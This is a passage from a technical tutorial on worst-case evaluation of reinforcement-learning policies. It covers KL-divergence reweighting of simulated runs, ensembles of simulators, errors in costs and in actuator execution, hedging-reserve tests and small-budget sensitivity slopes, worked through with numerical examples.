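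This expression, the dual formula, replaces a search over the probabilities of all possible runs with a search over one number. Replacing the run costs with the negatives of the next-state values gives the one-variable formula for the least favourable row under a KL budget. In both cases, a smaller λ puts more weight on bad outcomes.

### The procedure, with an example

1. Run the frozen policy N times in the nominal simulator, or take existing runs, and record the total cost of each.
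2. Choose the KL radius ε.
3. Pick a trial λ, compute exp(c_i/λ) for every run, and divide by the sum so that the weights add up to 1. (Subtracting the highest cost from every cost first avoids numerical overflow and leaves the weights unchanged.)
4. Compute the divergence from equal weights, which is the sum of w_i × log(N × w_i).
5. Lower λ if the divergence is below ε and raise it if the divergence is above ε. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the two agree.
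6. Report the weighted average cost, together with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

Step 5 always converges to the answer, because lowering λ always increases the divergence. If ε is large enough to allow full weight on the worst run, the estimate is the cost of that run.

Suppose a run costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so the mean cost is 1.9. With a radius of 0.02, the search ends at λ = 15.6. The probability of the high cost rises to about 0.165 and the mean to about 2.48. Other values of λ give higher bounds, such as 2.56 at λ = 10 and 2.63 at λ = 30. The next table continues the example for a sample of 1,000 runs, 100 of which have the high cost.

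| KL radius | Probability of the high cost | Mean cost | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.90 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.165 | 2.48 | 955 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 3.31 | 785 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.46 | 366 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 7.20 | 206 |
| 2.31 or more | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs whose average would be about as precise as the weighted average. At a radius of 2.31, the 900 low-cost runs have zero weight, so the estimate depends only on the other 100.

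### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of runs, is also a worst case over alternative models. The budget here caps the density ratio, which is a run's probability under the alternative model divided by its probability under the nominal model. With a cap of 5, no run can be more than five times as likely under an alternative model as under the nominal one.

The most harmful alternative gives the worst run as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until no probability is left. With a cap of 5, all the probability is spread evenly over the worst fifth of the runs, so the mean under this alternative is the average over that fifth. In the earlier example of ten runs, each run's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The two worst runs, which return 3 and 1, get a probability of 0.5 each, and the mean is 2, the same as the CVaR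 at the worst 20%.

The same mean cost can therefore be the average over the worst runs of a correct model or the average over all runs of a wrong one. In the two-outcome example, a KL radius of 0.02 gives the same mean cost as the CVaR over the worst 61% of runs. This percentage depends on the distribution of costs, so a tester cannot use it to convert a radius into a CVaR level for another policy.

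A density cap works poorly for long runs because small errors at each step multiply. Suppose a part fails with probability 0.1 at each of 50 independent steps in the nominal model, but the true probability is 0.2. A run with ten failures is then about 9 times as likely under the true model as under the nominal one, and a run with 15 failures is more than 500 times as likely, so a cap of 5 excludes the true model. The KL divergence between the two distributions of runs is only 2.2, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over runs rather than taking the largest ratio.

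### Missing events and overweighted runs

Reweighting cannot give weight to an event that never occurred in the sample. An accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 runs, and if it is absent, the estimate ignores it at every radius. An accident with a nominal probability of 0.3% still has about a 5% chance of being absent. A radius of 0.02 allows an alternative model to raise that nominal probability to about 1.9%, so if the accident costs 1,000 and is absent from the sample, the estimate misses about 19 units of cost.

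If the tester knows which rare event to look for, they can solve this by simulating it more often. Suppose the tester raises an accident's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 in the simulator, so that about 100 runs in 1,000 contain it. Each run with the accident then starts with a weight factor of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and each run without it starts with 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The tester rescales these factors to sum to 1 and uses them in place of the equal probabilities p_i in the formula. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

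The Wasserstein distance is another option, because it lets probability move to outcomes that are not in the sample. Feng and Schlögl (2018), in *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance*, propose it for this kind of model risk and describe their approach as accounting for all alternative models. The tester has to choose carefully what the distance compares. If it compares the costs of runs, the worst-case mean is just the nominal mean plus the radius, which gives the tester no new information about the policy. If it compares the simulator's inputs, such as gust speeds, the tester has to run the policy on the altered inputs to find the resulting costs, so the method no longer avoids new simulations.

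Small samples make the estimate too optimistic on average, as they do when a tester estimates rows of transition probabilities. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of a sample average is on average below the logarithm of the true average. In the two-outcome example with ten runs, there is a 35% chance that none has the high cost, in which case the worst-case estimate is 1. The average estimate over all possible samples of ten is about 2.33, while the correct value is 2.48.

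Kim and Sreenath suggest a safety margin of about λ × √(log(1/ξ)/m), where m is the number of samples and ξ the accepted probability of error. Applied as written, with 1,000 runs and ξ = 0.05, it would add 0.86 to the estimate of 2.48. That is more than the 0.58 difference between the worst case and the nominal mean, and much more than the estimate's standard error of about 0.11. They also suggest the bootstrap, which is more useful here. The tester draws new samples from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the worst case each time to see how much it varies.

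If the cost has such heavy tails that the nominal average of exp(cost/λ) is infinite for every λ, the true worst-case cost is infinite at any positive radius. The estimate from a finite sample is still finite, so it looks normal, but it tends to keep growing as the tester adds runs. This problem does not arise when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, because returns are then bounded too.

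A low effective sample size indicates uneven weights, but the effective sample size can be high even when the estimate depends largely on a single run. Suppose 999 runs each have a cost of 1 and one run has a cost of 100. A radius of 0.02 raises the weight of the high-cost run from 0.1% to 1.24%, which raises the mean cost from 1.10 to 2.23. The effective sample size is still 884, but that one run accounts for more than half of the weighted cost and all of the increase. The true nominal probability of such a run could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

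The same calculation gives about 3 when applied to each run's share of the weighted cost instead of its weight. This second figure is the better warning when costs are very uneven. The tester should also replay the most heavily weighted runs, which may contain a real danger or a fault in the simulator.

Both figures become unreliable at large radii. Kim and Sreenath point out that putting all the weight on the worst of m samples requires a divergence of log m, which is 6.9 for 1,000 runs. A tester who chooses a radius of 7 therefore gets the cost of the worst run in the sample, and simulating more runs will probably turn up a worse one.

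### Changes that no physical model would produce

A radius for whole runs is on a different scale from a radius for one step. When the policy and starting state are fixed, the KL divergence between two distributions of runs is the sum of the expected divergences between the rows of transition probabilities at each step. A radius of 0.02 at every step of a 100-step run can therefore add up to 2 for the run. Reweighting whole runs with a radius of 2 covers every model that stays within 0.02 at each step, but also models whose entire divergence falls in one critical step.

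Lam studies a queue in which customers arrive at a single server at a rate of 0.7 per unit of time and service takes 1 unit on average. The times between arrivals and the service times are both exponentially distributed. The 100th customer waits more than 1 unit with probability 0.519. Lam asks how far this probability could rise if the service times followed some other distribution, the same for every customer, within a KL radius of 0.005 around the exponential. That radius corresponds to an error of about 10% in the service rate.

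Over 100 service times, the divergence can add up to 0.5. Reweighting whole runs with that total as the radius raises the probability of a long wait to 0.96. Lam's approximation for small radii, which keeps the service-time distribution the same for every customer, gives about 0.64. Most of the higher figure comes from alternatives in which service times depend on one another, so that customers who take longer to serve arrive when the queue is already long.

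For the two conveyor belts, whole-run reweighting gives a probability of damage that is impossible at any level of friction. A parcel is damaged if it slides on the first belt and sticks on the second. The probability of this is at most 25%, which occurs when parcels slide half the time. If the nominal model already has parcels sliding half the time, no other level of friction can make damage more likely. Reweighting the runs with a radius of 0.02 nevertheless raises the probability to 34%, because it treats "slides, then sticks" as an outcome that can become more likely by itself.

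Requiring every step to share one altered distribution removes such alternatives, but the problem is then no longer convex, so a search can get stuck in a local optimum. Lam shows that, for small radii, the weight on each possible service time is again exponential. The exponent now uses the expected cost given that service time, summed over all the customers who could have had it, instead of the run's cost. That expected cost depends on the altered distribution, so the weights appear on both sides of the equation. Lam writes that these weights cannot be computed exactly in the queue example, so he approximates the worst case for small radii.

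Reweighting whole runs can also distort the probabilities of random events that the tester has no reason to doubt. If the policy chooses some actions at random, reweighting gives more weight to runs in which the policy happened to choose badly, even though the tester knows its action probabilities exactly. Lam describes a simple correction, averaging over the trusted randomness before reweighting. For each draw of the uncertain inputs, such as the wind during a run, the tester simulates several runs with fresh draws of everything else, averages their costs, and reweights the averages.

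The correction can remove the entire gap between the average and worst-case cost. Suppose the cost of 10 in the two-outcome example occurs only when the policy's own random choice goes wrong, whatever the wind does. Every wind pattern then has an average cost of 1.9, so reweighting the patterns has no effect and the worst case is 1.9 instead of 2.48. Each pattern needs enough runs for a reliable average, because with only a few, some patterns will look worse than others by chance.

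In one setting, alternatives of every kind are acceptable and the radius follows from a proof. If a policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its readings, an attacker with a combined budget B can change the distribution of whole runs by a KL divergence of at most B²/(2σ²), which is 0.125 when B is half of σ. In the earlier example of a policy that returns 0, 100 or 200 with a mean of 175, reweighting at this radius gives a worst-case mean of about 144. The formula for smoothed policies gave 151 for the same budget. The reweighting bound is a little looser because the KL ball contains alternatives that no attack on the readings could produce.

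### Reweighting an ensemble of models

A tester can keep the alternatives physical by reweighting whole simulators instead of individual runs. Kim and Sreenath do this while training policies. They build an ensemble of simulators with different parameters, such as mass and friction, and give each a prior weight. The adversary may shift weight towards the simulators in which the policy does badly, as long as the KL divergence from the prior weights stays within a budget. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with each simulator's score in place of a run's cost.

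Suppose a tester runs a frozen policy on five floors, from rough to slippery, and finds average returns of 100, 98, 95, 80 and 40. With equal prior weights, the mean is 82.6. The worst-case reweighting within a KL budget of 0.2 raises the weight of the slipperiest floor from 20% to 47% and lowers the mean to about 67. Putting all the weight on that floor would require a KL budget of log 5, or about 1.61.

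Each run in this calculation is simulated with one constant level of friction, so the conveyor belt problem disappears. No weighting of the friction levels can raise the probability of damage above 25%, however many levels the ensemble contains.

The figure of 67 is the worst case over the prior weights, not over individual floors. It suits a fleet of robots that will work on many floors, when the share of slippery floors is uncertain. If a single robot will work on one floor, and the tester knows only that the floor is one of these five, the worst-case value is 40, which the weighted average does not show.

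Kim and Sreenath's scores are too rough for evaluation. They score each simulator by taking one step in it from states that the policy visited, then using a trained value network to estimate how good the next states are. This takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, but it relies on the network's estimates and can miss harm that builds up over many steps. A tester with a finished policy can instead do complete runs in every simulator.

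Their experiments do suggest that the reweighting emphasizes settings that matter. They trained policies for a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, with and without reweighting, then scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Policies trained on evenly weighted simulators did about as well as the others within 10% of the nominal values but lost more of their return further out. Both versions also trained against a second adversary that tilted individual transitions, so the difference comes from the ensemble weights. They did not test how close a reweighted average comes to the true worst case of a fixed policy.

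Kim and Sreenath object to searching a finite list of models because the worst one may lie between two entries. Reweighting a finite ensemble can miss the worst model for the same reason. They prove that the error from using K simulators in place of a continuous range shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many simulators.

Chance errors in the average returns have the opposite effect, because a simulator whose average is low by chance gets extra weight. The tester can correct this by keeping the weights fixed and re-estimating the returns from fresh runs, as with a single worst setting.

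## Errors in costs and in execution

A wrong price is the easiest error to evaluate because it changes only what a run costs. If repairs cost more than assumed, the machine fails as often as before and the policy orders the same repairs. The tester only has to multiply the number of repairs by the actual price.

### Repricing the same runs

The count must be discounted because a repair ten steps from now adds less to the total than one today. Starting from a working machine, the policy spends 8.59 discounted steps running it and 1.41 repairing it, which sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. These are the policy's discounted visit frequencies, or occupancy measure. Multiplying them by the rewards gives 8.59375 × 1 − 1.40625 × 0.2 = 8.3125, which is the nominal value again.

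A working machine needs 1.40625 discounted repair steps on average, so if each step costs 0.3 instead of 0.2, the machine's value falls by 0.1 × 1.40625 = 0.1406, to 8.172. A broken machine needs 2.97, so its value falls by 0.297. The loss is proportional to the error, whatever its size. When every cost has its own limit, in the worst case each one takes its most harmful value. If the income from a working machine could also be 0.1 lower than assumed, each of the 10 discounted steps could lose 0.1, for a total loss of 1.

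For a neural policy, the tester can estimate the visit frequencies from ordinary simulated runs. The runs should record the quantities that determine the cost, such as the number of repairs or the energy used, as well as the total, so that the tester can recompute the cost of the same runs under any tariff. This works even when the cost formula changes form, for example when a fine starts at a lower threshold, although the loss is then no longer proportional to the error.

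Repricing existing runs fails if the policy's actions depend on prices. For example, a policy that takes the current repair quote as input and postpones repairs above 0.25 would act differently if the price rose to 0.3, so the tester would have to simulate new runs. Repricing still works if the higher price changes the bill but not the policy's input.

The same counts show whether a price error could reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose a second policy hires a faster repair crew, which charges 0.5 per step and succeeds with probability 0.9. A working machine is then worth 8.65, with only 0.9 discounted repair steps. If each crew's price may be off by 0.1, the worst case for the faster crew is that it charges 0.6 and the slower one charges 0.1. The values are then 8.56 and 8.45, so the faster crew is still the better choice. If the faster crew's price is too low and the slower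 crew's is too high by the same amount, the ranking reverses once that amount exceeds 0.146. If only the faster crew's price is wrong, the ranking reverses only when that price is more than 0.375 too low. If a shortage of parts raises both prices equally, the faster crew's lead grows, because it works for fewer steps.

### Limits on the combined error

Giving each cost its own limit assumes that every price can be wrong by the full amount at once. A tester who finds this too pessimistic can limit the combined size of the errors instead, measured for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that the worst case is then

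worst-case value = nominal value − α × ‖d‖

where α is the limit on the combined error and ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared visit frequencies. Other ways of measuring the combined error give the same formula with a different norm of d.

For a working machine, ‖d‖ is 8.71, so a limit of 0.1 lowers the value by 0.871. The most harmful errors are proportional to the visit frequencies, so almost all of the allowed error goes into the income of a working machine, which falls by 0.099, while the repair bill rises by only 0.016. An owner who is mainly unsure about the repair bill would learn almost nothing from this test. Weighting the errors before combining them solves the problem, and Gadot and colleagues extend their result to weighted norms.

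| What the limit of 0.1 applies to | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| The repair bill alone | 0.141 |
| The sum of the two errors | 0.859 |
| The square root of the sum of their squares | 0.871 |
| Each error separately | 1.000 |

The formula penalises policies that spend most of their time in a few states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, a policy that spreads its visits evenly over 100 states loses 0.1, while one that stays in a single state loses 1. The penalty is reasonable if the errors in different states are separate quantities that share one limit.

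The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Splitting the working state into four identical copies, visited equally often, cuts the machine's loss from 0.871 to 0.452, although the machine is unchanged. The loss falls because the attacker now has to spread its budget over four incomes that are really one. The tester should therefore apply the limit to the actual prices, which may be few, rather than to every state in the model.

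Linked errors in the dynamics can make the worst case strongly NP-hard to compute, but linked errors in costs do not cause this difficulty. The visit frequencies stay fixed while the attacker chooses the costs, so the return is a weighted sum of the costs. If linear inequalities define the allowed costs, finding the worst case is a linear program. Gadot and colleagues show that the usual recursion would be too pessimistic because it allows the full error in every state at once. For the machine, it would give a loss of 1 instead of 0.871.

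Another possible error budget gives each state its own limit, shared by the actions available there. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that evaluating a policy then requires only one extra term in each state, the limit multiplied by the norm of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to choose between two repair firms, and the combined error in their prices is at most 0.1. The Euclidean norm of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.707, so the expected cost of each repair step rises by up to 0.071. A policy that always hires the same firm could pay 0.1 more. The coin toss lowers the worst-case increase only because the two prices share a limit. If each price could be wrong by 0.1 separately, either policy could pay 0.1 more.

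Such formulas greatly reduce computation. Using one, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a grid of 25 squares in 0.02 seconds. Solving a minimisation numerically at every pass gave the same value but took 54.8 seconds. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds.

That test also allowed errors in the transition probabilities, for which the paper derives a second penalty. This penalty is proportional to the norm of the state values, and it can be far too pessimistic because the uncertainty set includes rows whose probabilities do not sum to 1. At the machine's nominal values, the norm is 10.5. If the rows had to sum to 1, errors could only move probability from one state to the other, and the harm would be proportional to the difference between the states' values, which is 1.875. The penalty is about eight times as large as it would be under that constraint.

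Some cost errors affect every policy equally. If each step costs 0.01 more than assumed and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy's return falls by 0.1. The same is true of any error that adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state. These additions cancel along the run and leave only −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes such errors from the adversary's options during training and reports substantially higher worst-case returns on a small grid task. An evaluation should still include them if the policy has to earn a stated amount, because they can lower its return below that amount. They do not affect a comparison of two policies under the same cost model.

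### Actions carried out wrongly

An execution error occurs when the system carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. A repair order may get lost, or a worn motor may deliver less torque than the policy commanded. Unlike an error in costs, an execution error changes the system's next state.

An attacker who can swap the machine's two actions with probability 0.1 at each step does the same harm as one who can falsify the sensor with that probability, because a false reading always makes this policy take the opposite action. A working machine is again worth 7.335.

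A policy that ignores its sensor and always runs the machine has a nominal value of 5.26, which no false reading can lower. But an attacker who swaps actions can lower it to 4.86 by replacing production with a needless repair. The attacker doesn't swap actions when the machine is broken, because a repair would then help the owner.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study continuous actions such as motor torques. At each step the policy chooses an action a, and an attacker who knows the state adds an error δ, each component of which is at most ε in size. The system carries out a + δ. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of carrying out action a in state s satisfies

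Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [minimum over δ of the average of Q(s′, a′ + δ) over the policy's choices a′]

Repeated passes converge to the worst-case value, as they do for errors in the dynamics and observations. The minimum is taken outside the average over the policy's actions, so the attacker must fix δ before the policy randomly draws an action. An attacker who saw the action first could do at least as much harm, and exactly as much if the policy does not randomise.

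Two earlier models by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor suit other kinds of fault. In one, there is a fixed probability that the attacker's action replaces the policy's, as in the machine example. In the other, the system carries out a weighted average of the two actions. If the policy commands a torque of 0.8 and the attacker chooses −1, a weight of 0.1 on the attacker's action gives a torque of 0.62. The replacement model suits occasional failures such as lost orders, while Nie and colleagues' model better describes constant small inaccuracies.

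Nie and colleagues tested policies for simulated walking robots. The policies were trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, without any defence. Random errors can be any size up to the limit, while "full-size" errors have random directions but are always at the limit. The one-step attack, like Robust Sarsa, minimises a value function that does not account for later attacks, whereas the planning attack uses one that does, learned from the recursion above.

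| Task and algorithm | No error | Random | Full-size random | One-step attack | Planning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker, PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Walker, TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
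| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

Random errors lowered the scores of six of the seven policies by less than 20%, while the planning attack lowered every policy's score by more than half. The Ant policy trained with TD3 lost 2% of its score to random errors and 87% to the planning attack. The one-step attack lowered that policy's score by only 38%, so most of the planning attack's damage came from errors that set up later harm.

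Nie and colleagues' defence trains the policy on both value functions, and it had the highest score under the planning attack in every task. On Ant with TD3, the attack reduced the defended policy's score from 6,228 to 2,853, a much smaller percentage loss than without the defence. On HalfCheetah, the defended policy's score fell from 12,088 to 3,228. It lost 73%, compared with 70% for the undefended policy, so its higher score under attack comes from its higher score without an attack.

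All these attacks rely on fitted networks and an approximate search for δ, so the scores are upper bounds on the worst case. The defence also trains against the same kind of value function that guides the strongest attack, so a different attacker might find weaknesses this one misses. An obvious candidate is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. For Ant, it would need to output only eight errors, one per motor, which is far fewer than an attack on the readings needs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tests medical treatment policies in a similar way. It trains a new adversary against each frozen policy for 2,000 updates, averages the score over 32 repetitions, and describes the result as an upper estimate.

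Faults in real motors may be simpler than errors that an attacker chooses anew at every step. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models worn or badly calibrated actuators by multiplying each action by a factor that stays fixed for the whole episode. If commands range from −1 to 1, a motor that delivers 10% too little torque always stays within an additive error budget of 0.1. A worst-case score for that budget therefore covers this fault but may be much too pessimistic. The tester can get a closer estimate by running the policy at several fixed factors.

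The paper notes that its model does not cover delays between actions and their effects, or saturation, where an actuator cannot exceed some limit. An additive budget may not cover them either. If a motor can deliver at most 0.7 and the policy commands 1, it falls short by 0.3, which is three times a budget of 0.1. With a one-step delay, the motor carries out the previous command, which may be the opposite of the current one. To model this delay, the simulator has to keep the previous command as part of its state. Both faults are easy to simulate, so testers should do that directly instead of trying to cover them with a larger ε.

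### Hedging and what it costs

Price errors matter a lot in finance, where a policy's own trades determine how much it pays. Sakuma scored learned and classical hedging policies in three simulated markets.

Suppose a bank sells a customer the right to buy a share in a year at today's price of 1. If the share ends the year at 1.30, the bank has to pay out 0.30. To protect itself, or hedge, the bank holds a fraction of a share, which gains value when the expected payout rises. The fraction it should hold, called delta, moves towards 1 as the share price rises and towards 0 as it falls, so the bank has to keep trading throughout the year.

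Every trade costs money. Buyers pay a little more than the middle of the quoted prices and sellers receive a little less, and the distance from the middle is the half-spread. A large order also moves the price against the trader, which is known as market impact. Both costs rise when liquidity is poor, meaning that few other people are willing to trade. In Sakuma's model, a trade worth X costs

m × (s × X + κ × X²)

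where s is the half-spread, κ sets the market impact, and m is 1 in normal periods and higher in stressed ones. In the low-liquidity market, s is 0.0025, κ is 0.008 and m rises to 20. Trading half a share at a price of 1 costs 0.00325 in a normal period and 0.065 in a stressed one. The option itself is worth only 0.168, and this market is in its stressed state 44% of the time.

The policies do not observe m, so an error in trading costs does not change their trades. If s and κ are both 10% higher than assumed, each run's trading costs rise by 10%, and so does the worst-case average over reweighted runs, for any radius.

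### The reserve and the cap on hedging error

Sakuma ranks policies by the reserve a bank would need for the costs of hedging. For each run, he adds up the trading costs, the interest on borrowed cash and the cost of funding the collateral that the position requires. The reserve is the highest average total that reweighting the runs can produce within a KL radius, computed with the dual formula. He applies the same reweighting to all three costs. The radius is 0.006 in the high- and low-liquidity markets and 0.005 in the middle one.

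A bank that never hedges pays almost none of these costs, so ranking policies by the reserve alone would favour not hedging. Sakuma therefore also measures the hedging error, the amount by which the payout exceeds the option's price plus the trading gains, and averages it over the worst 5% of runs. Without hedging, this tail error is 10.6 times that of a simple reference rule in the high-liquidity market, 8.5 times in the middle one and 7.0 times in the low-liquidity one. A policy qualifies only if its tail error is no higher than the reference rule's.

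The reference rule keeps the holding within 0.10 of delta. When the holding falls outside this band, the rule trades just enough to bring it back to the nearest edge. The other classical candidates use different widths, and some widen the band when delta is changing quickly. The learned candidates include networks that choose the holding directly and networks that choose a band. "Sparse" versions of the direct networks carry out a proposed trade only if it exceeds a threshold.

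Sakuma compared 20 candidates in the high-liquidity market and 27 in each of the other markets. He chose the qualifying candidate with the lowest reserve on five sets of simulated runs, then tested it on 20 new sets of 5,000 runs each. For learned candidates, he averaged the results of three separately trained networks.

| Market | Reserve, reference rule | Selected policy | Its reserve | Change in reserve | Change in tail error |
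|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High liquidity | 0.005243 | Classical, variable band | 0.005235 | −0.1% | −3.0% |
| Middle liquidity | 0.01204 | Classical, variable band | 0.01186 | −1.6% | −2.9% |
| Low liquidity | 0.1473 | Learned, sparse trading | 0.1411 | −4.2% | −2.2% |

The learned policy beat the reference rule only in the low-liquidity market, where a bank using the reference rule would have to set aside 88% of the option's value. It required a smaller reserve in all 20 test sets, and each of the three networks lowered the reserve by between 3.5% and 5.2%. Almost all of the saving came from lower trading costs. If the initial purchase is excluded because the bank already holds the position it needs, the reserve is 0.1070 with the learned policy and 0.1143 with the reference rule, a saving of 6.4%.

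The learned policy's advantage disappears when the bank accepts more risk. With the cap at 1.2 times the reference rule's tail error, Sakuma's procedure selects a wider variable band, which cuts the low-liquidity reserve by 14.9%. At 1.5 times, an even wider band cuts it by 26.3%, although its tail error slightly exceeds the cap on the test runs. Sakuma tried trading thresholds only up to 0.125 for the learned policy but bands up to 0.20, so he did not test an equally relaxed learned policy. Extrapolating the learned policy's two reported results linearly to the tail error of the band selected at 1.2 times gives a reserve of about 0.127, compared with 0.125 for the band, so a higher threshold would probably not have changed which policy was selected.

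### Weaknesses in the hedging test

Sakuma stress-tests the costs but computes the hedging error under the nominal model. Within a KL radius of 0.006, the probability of the worst 5% of hedging outcomes can rise to about 7.6%. This would increase the tail error of both the reference rule and the learned policy, so the learned policy might still qualify. But its margin is only 2.2%, and the nominal figures do not show whether it would.

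The simulated liquidity is also independent of share prices. In a real crisis, large price moves can coincide with poor liquidity, so a bank has to trade most when trading costs most. Reweighting the runs makes up for only part of this. *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment under Liquidity-Demand Stress* (Sakuma, 2026), an earlier study of classical bands, examined runs in the top 5% for both trading volume and illiquidity. The worst-case weights made such runs 15% to 44% more likely. If the two quantities were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, such runs would be nearly four times as likely as under independence.

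Sakuma took the KL radii from that earlier study, where he had matched them to a correlation of 0.4 for a band of width 0.10. He did not recalibrate them for the learned policies or the added funding and collateral costs.

The half-spread and the market impact stay fixed in the test. An error that scales both equally would barely affect the comparison, because trading costs would rise by the same percentage for every policy. An error in market impact alone could matter more. The sparse policy executes any trade above 0.075 in full, while a band rule trades only to the nearest edge. Market impact grows with the square of the trade size, so underestimating it would probably hurt the sparse policy more. Repricing the saved trades with a higher κ would measure the difference without a new simulation.

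The networks were also at a disadvantage because they were trained with 64 trading dates a year but tested with 252, and their training costs left out the stressed periods. A network trained on the test's dates and costs might do better than the ones Sakuma scored.

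## How fast performance falls at small budgets

The loss from an error in the costs is exactly proportional to the error. For small errors in the dynamics, the loss is nearly proportional to the budget, or to its square root if the budget is a KL radius. The constant of proportionality is the slope of the worst-case value at zero budget, measured against the budget or its square root accordingly. A tester can compute this slope from the nominal model alone, without searching for the worst case, and multiply it by a small budget, or by the square root of a small KL radius, to estimate the loss.

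### Moving probability mass

Suppose the machine's failure probability rises by a small amount x. Each time the policy runs a working machine, the machine is then x more likely to break. The nominal values of the working and broken states differ by 8.3125 − 6.4375 = 1.875. This loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.9, and each visit lowers the value by 0.9 × 1.875 × x = 1.6875x. Starting from a working machine, the policy makes 8.59 discounted visits to the working state, so the total loss is about 14.5x. An increase of 0.05 should therefore lower the value to 7.587, compared with the exact value of 7.635.

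The same reasoning works for any number of states. If up to ε of the mass in every row can move, then

loss ≈ ε × sum over s and a of d(s, a) × γ × (highest next-state value − lowest next-state value)

where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The highest value is among next states that have positive nominal probability, because the mass has to come from somewhere. The lowest is among all the next states that the budget allows. If the reward depends on the next state, the tester adds it to γ times that state's value before comparing.

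The formula is approximate because it uses the nominal visit counts. With the visit counts of the perturbed model, it would give the exact loss for that model. For small errors the two sets of counts are almost the same, so using the nominal ones makes little difference. For large errors it can make a big difference, and in either direction:

| Error in the machine's dynamics | Value predicted by the slope | Exact value |
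|---|---|---|
| Failure probability 0.05 higher | 7.587 | 7.635 |
| Failure probability 0.3 higher | 3.96 | 5.25 |
| Repair probability 0.1 lower | 8.08 | 8.04 |
| Repair probability 0.4 lower | 7.36 | 6.14 |
| Both off by 0.1 | 6.625 | 6.625 |

When the failure probability rises by 0.3, the machine spends more time broken, so the discounted number of visits to the working state, where it can fail, drops from 8.59 to 6.04. The slope is calculated with 8.59 visits, so it overstates the loss. When the repair probability falls to 0.1, the discounted number of repair steps rises from 1.41 to 3.21, and the slope gives less than half of the true loss.

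If both rows are off by the same amount, the prediction is exact. Each visit to either state then lowers the value by the same amount, so the total loss does not depend on how the 10 discounted steps are divided between them. The worst-case value falls linearly until the budget reaches 0.5, where the repair probability reaches zero.

The slope also shows which errors matter most. An error in the failure probability lowers performance by 14.5 per unit, while an error in the repair probability lowers it by only 2.4, because the machine is rarely broken. An owner who has time to improve only one estimate should choose the failure probability.

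For a neural policy, the tester can estimate the visits from simulated runs and the next-state values from a value network trained on the fixed policy. Testing a physical parameter directly, such as friction, is often simpler. The tester changes the friction slightly, reruns the policy with the same random seeds, and divides the change in return by the change in friction. With different seeds, noise between runs would hide the effect of a small change.

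### A KL budget

The exact KL calculation multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to exp(cost/λ). When the radius is small, λ is large and the exponential is almost a straight line, so the factor is about 1 + (cost − mean cost)/λ. These factors raise the mean cost by the variance of the cost divided by λ. The divergence they use up is about the variance divided by 2λ². Setting the divergence equal to the radius ε and eliminating λ gives

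worst-case mean cost ≈ nominal mean + √(2ε) × standard deviation of the cost

In the example where a run costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, the mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 2.7. A radius of 0.02 gives √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, so the predicted worst case is 1.9 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 2.44. The exact figure is 2.48.

The loss grows with the square root of the radius ε, so cutting the radius to a hundredth of its size only cuts the loss to a tenth. A graph of the loss against ε therefore rises vertically at zero. Plotting the loss against √ε instead gives a finite slope.

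The approximation gets worse as the radius grows. It gives 3.11 at a radius of 0.1, where the exact cost is 3.31, and 5.72 at a radius of 1, where the exact cost is 7.20. Above a radius of 4.5, it predicts a mean cost of more than 10, which is impossible. The approximation is too low at moderate radii because the costs are skewed, and a few runs have much higher costs than the rest. If most runs had high costs and a few had low ones, it would be too high.

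If each row of transition probabilities has its own KL radius, the tester multiplies the standard deviation of the next-state value in each row by γ and the row's discounted visits, then adds up the results. For the machine with a radius of 0.0444 in each row, this predicts a value of 6.66, compared with the exact value of 6.38.

### A Wasserstein budget

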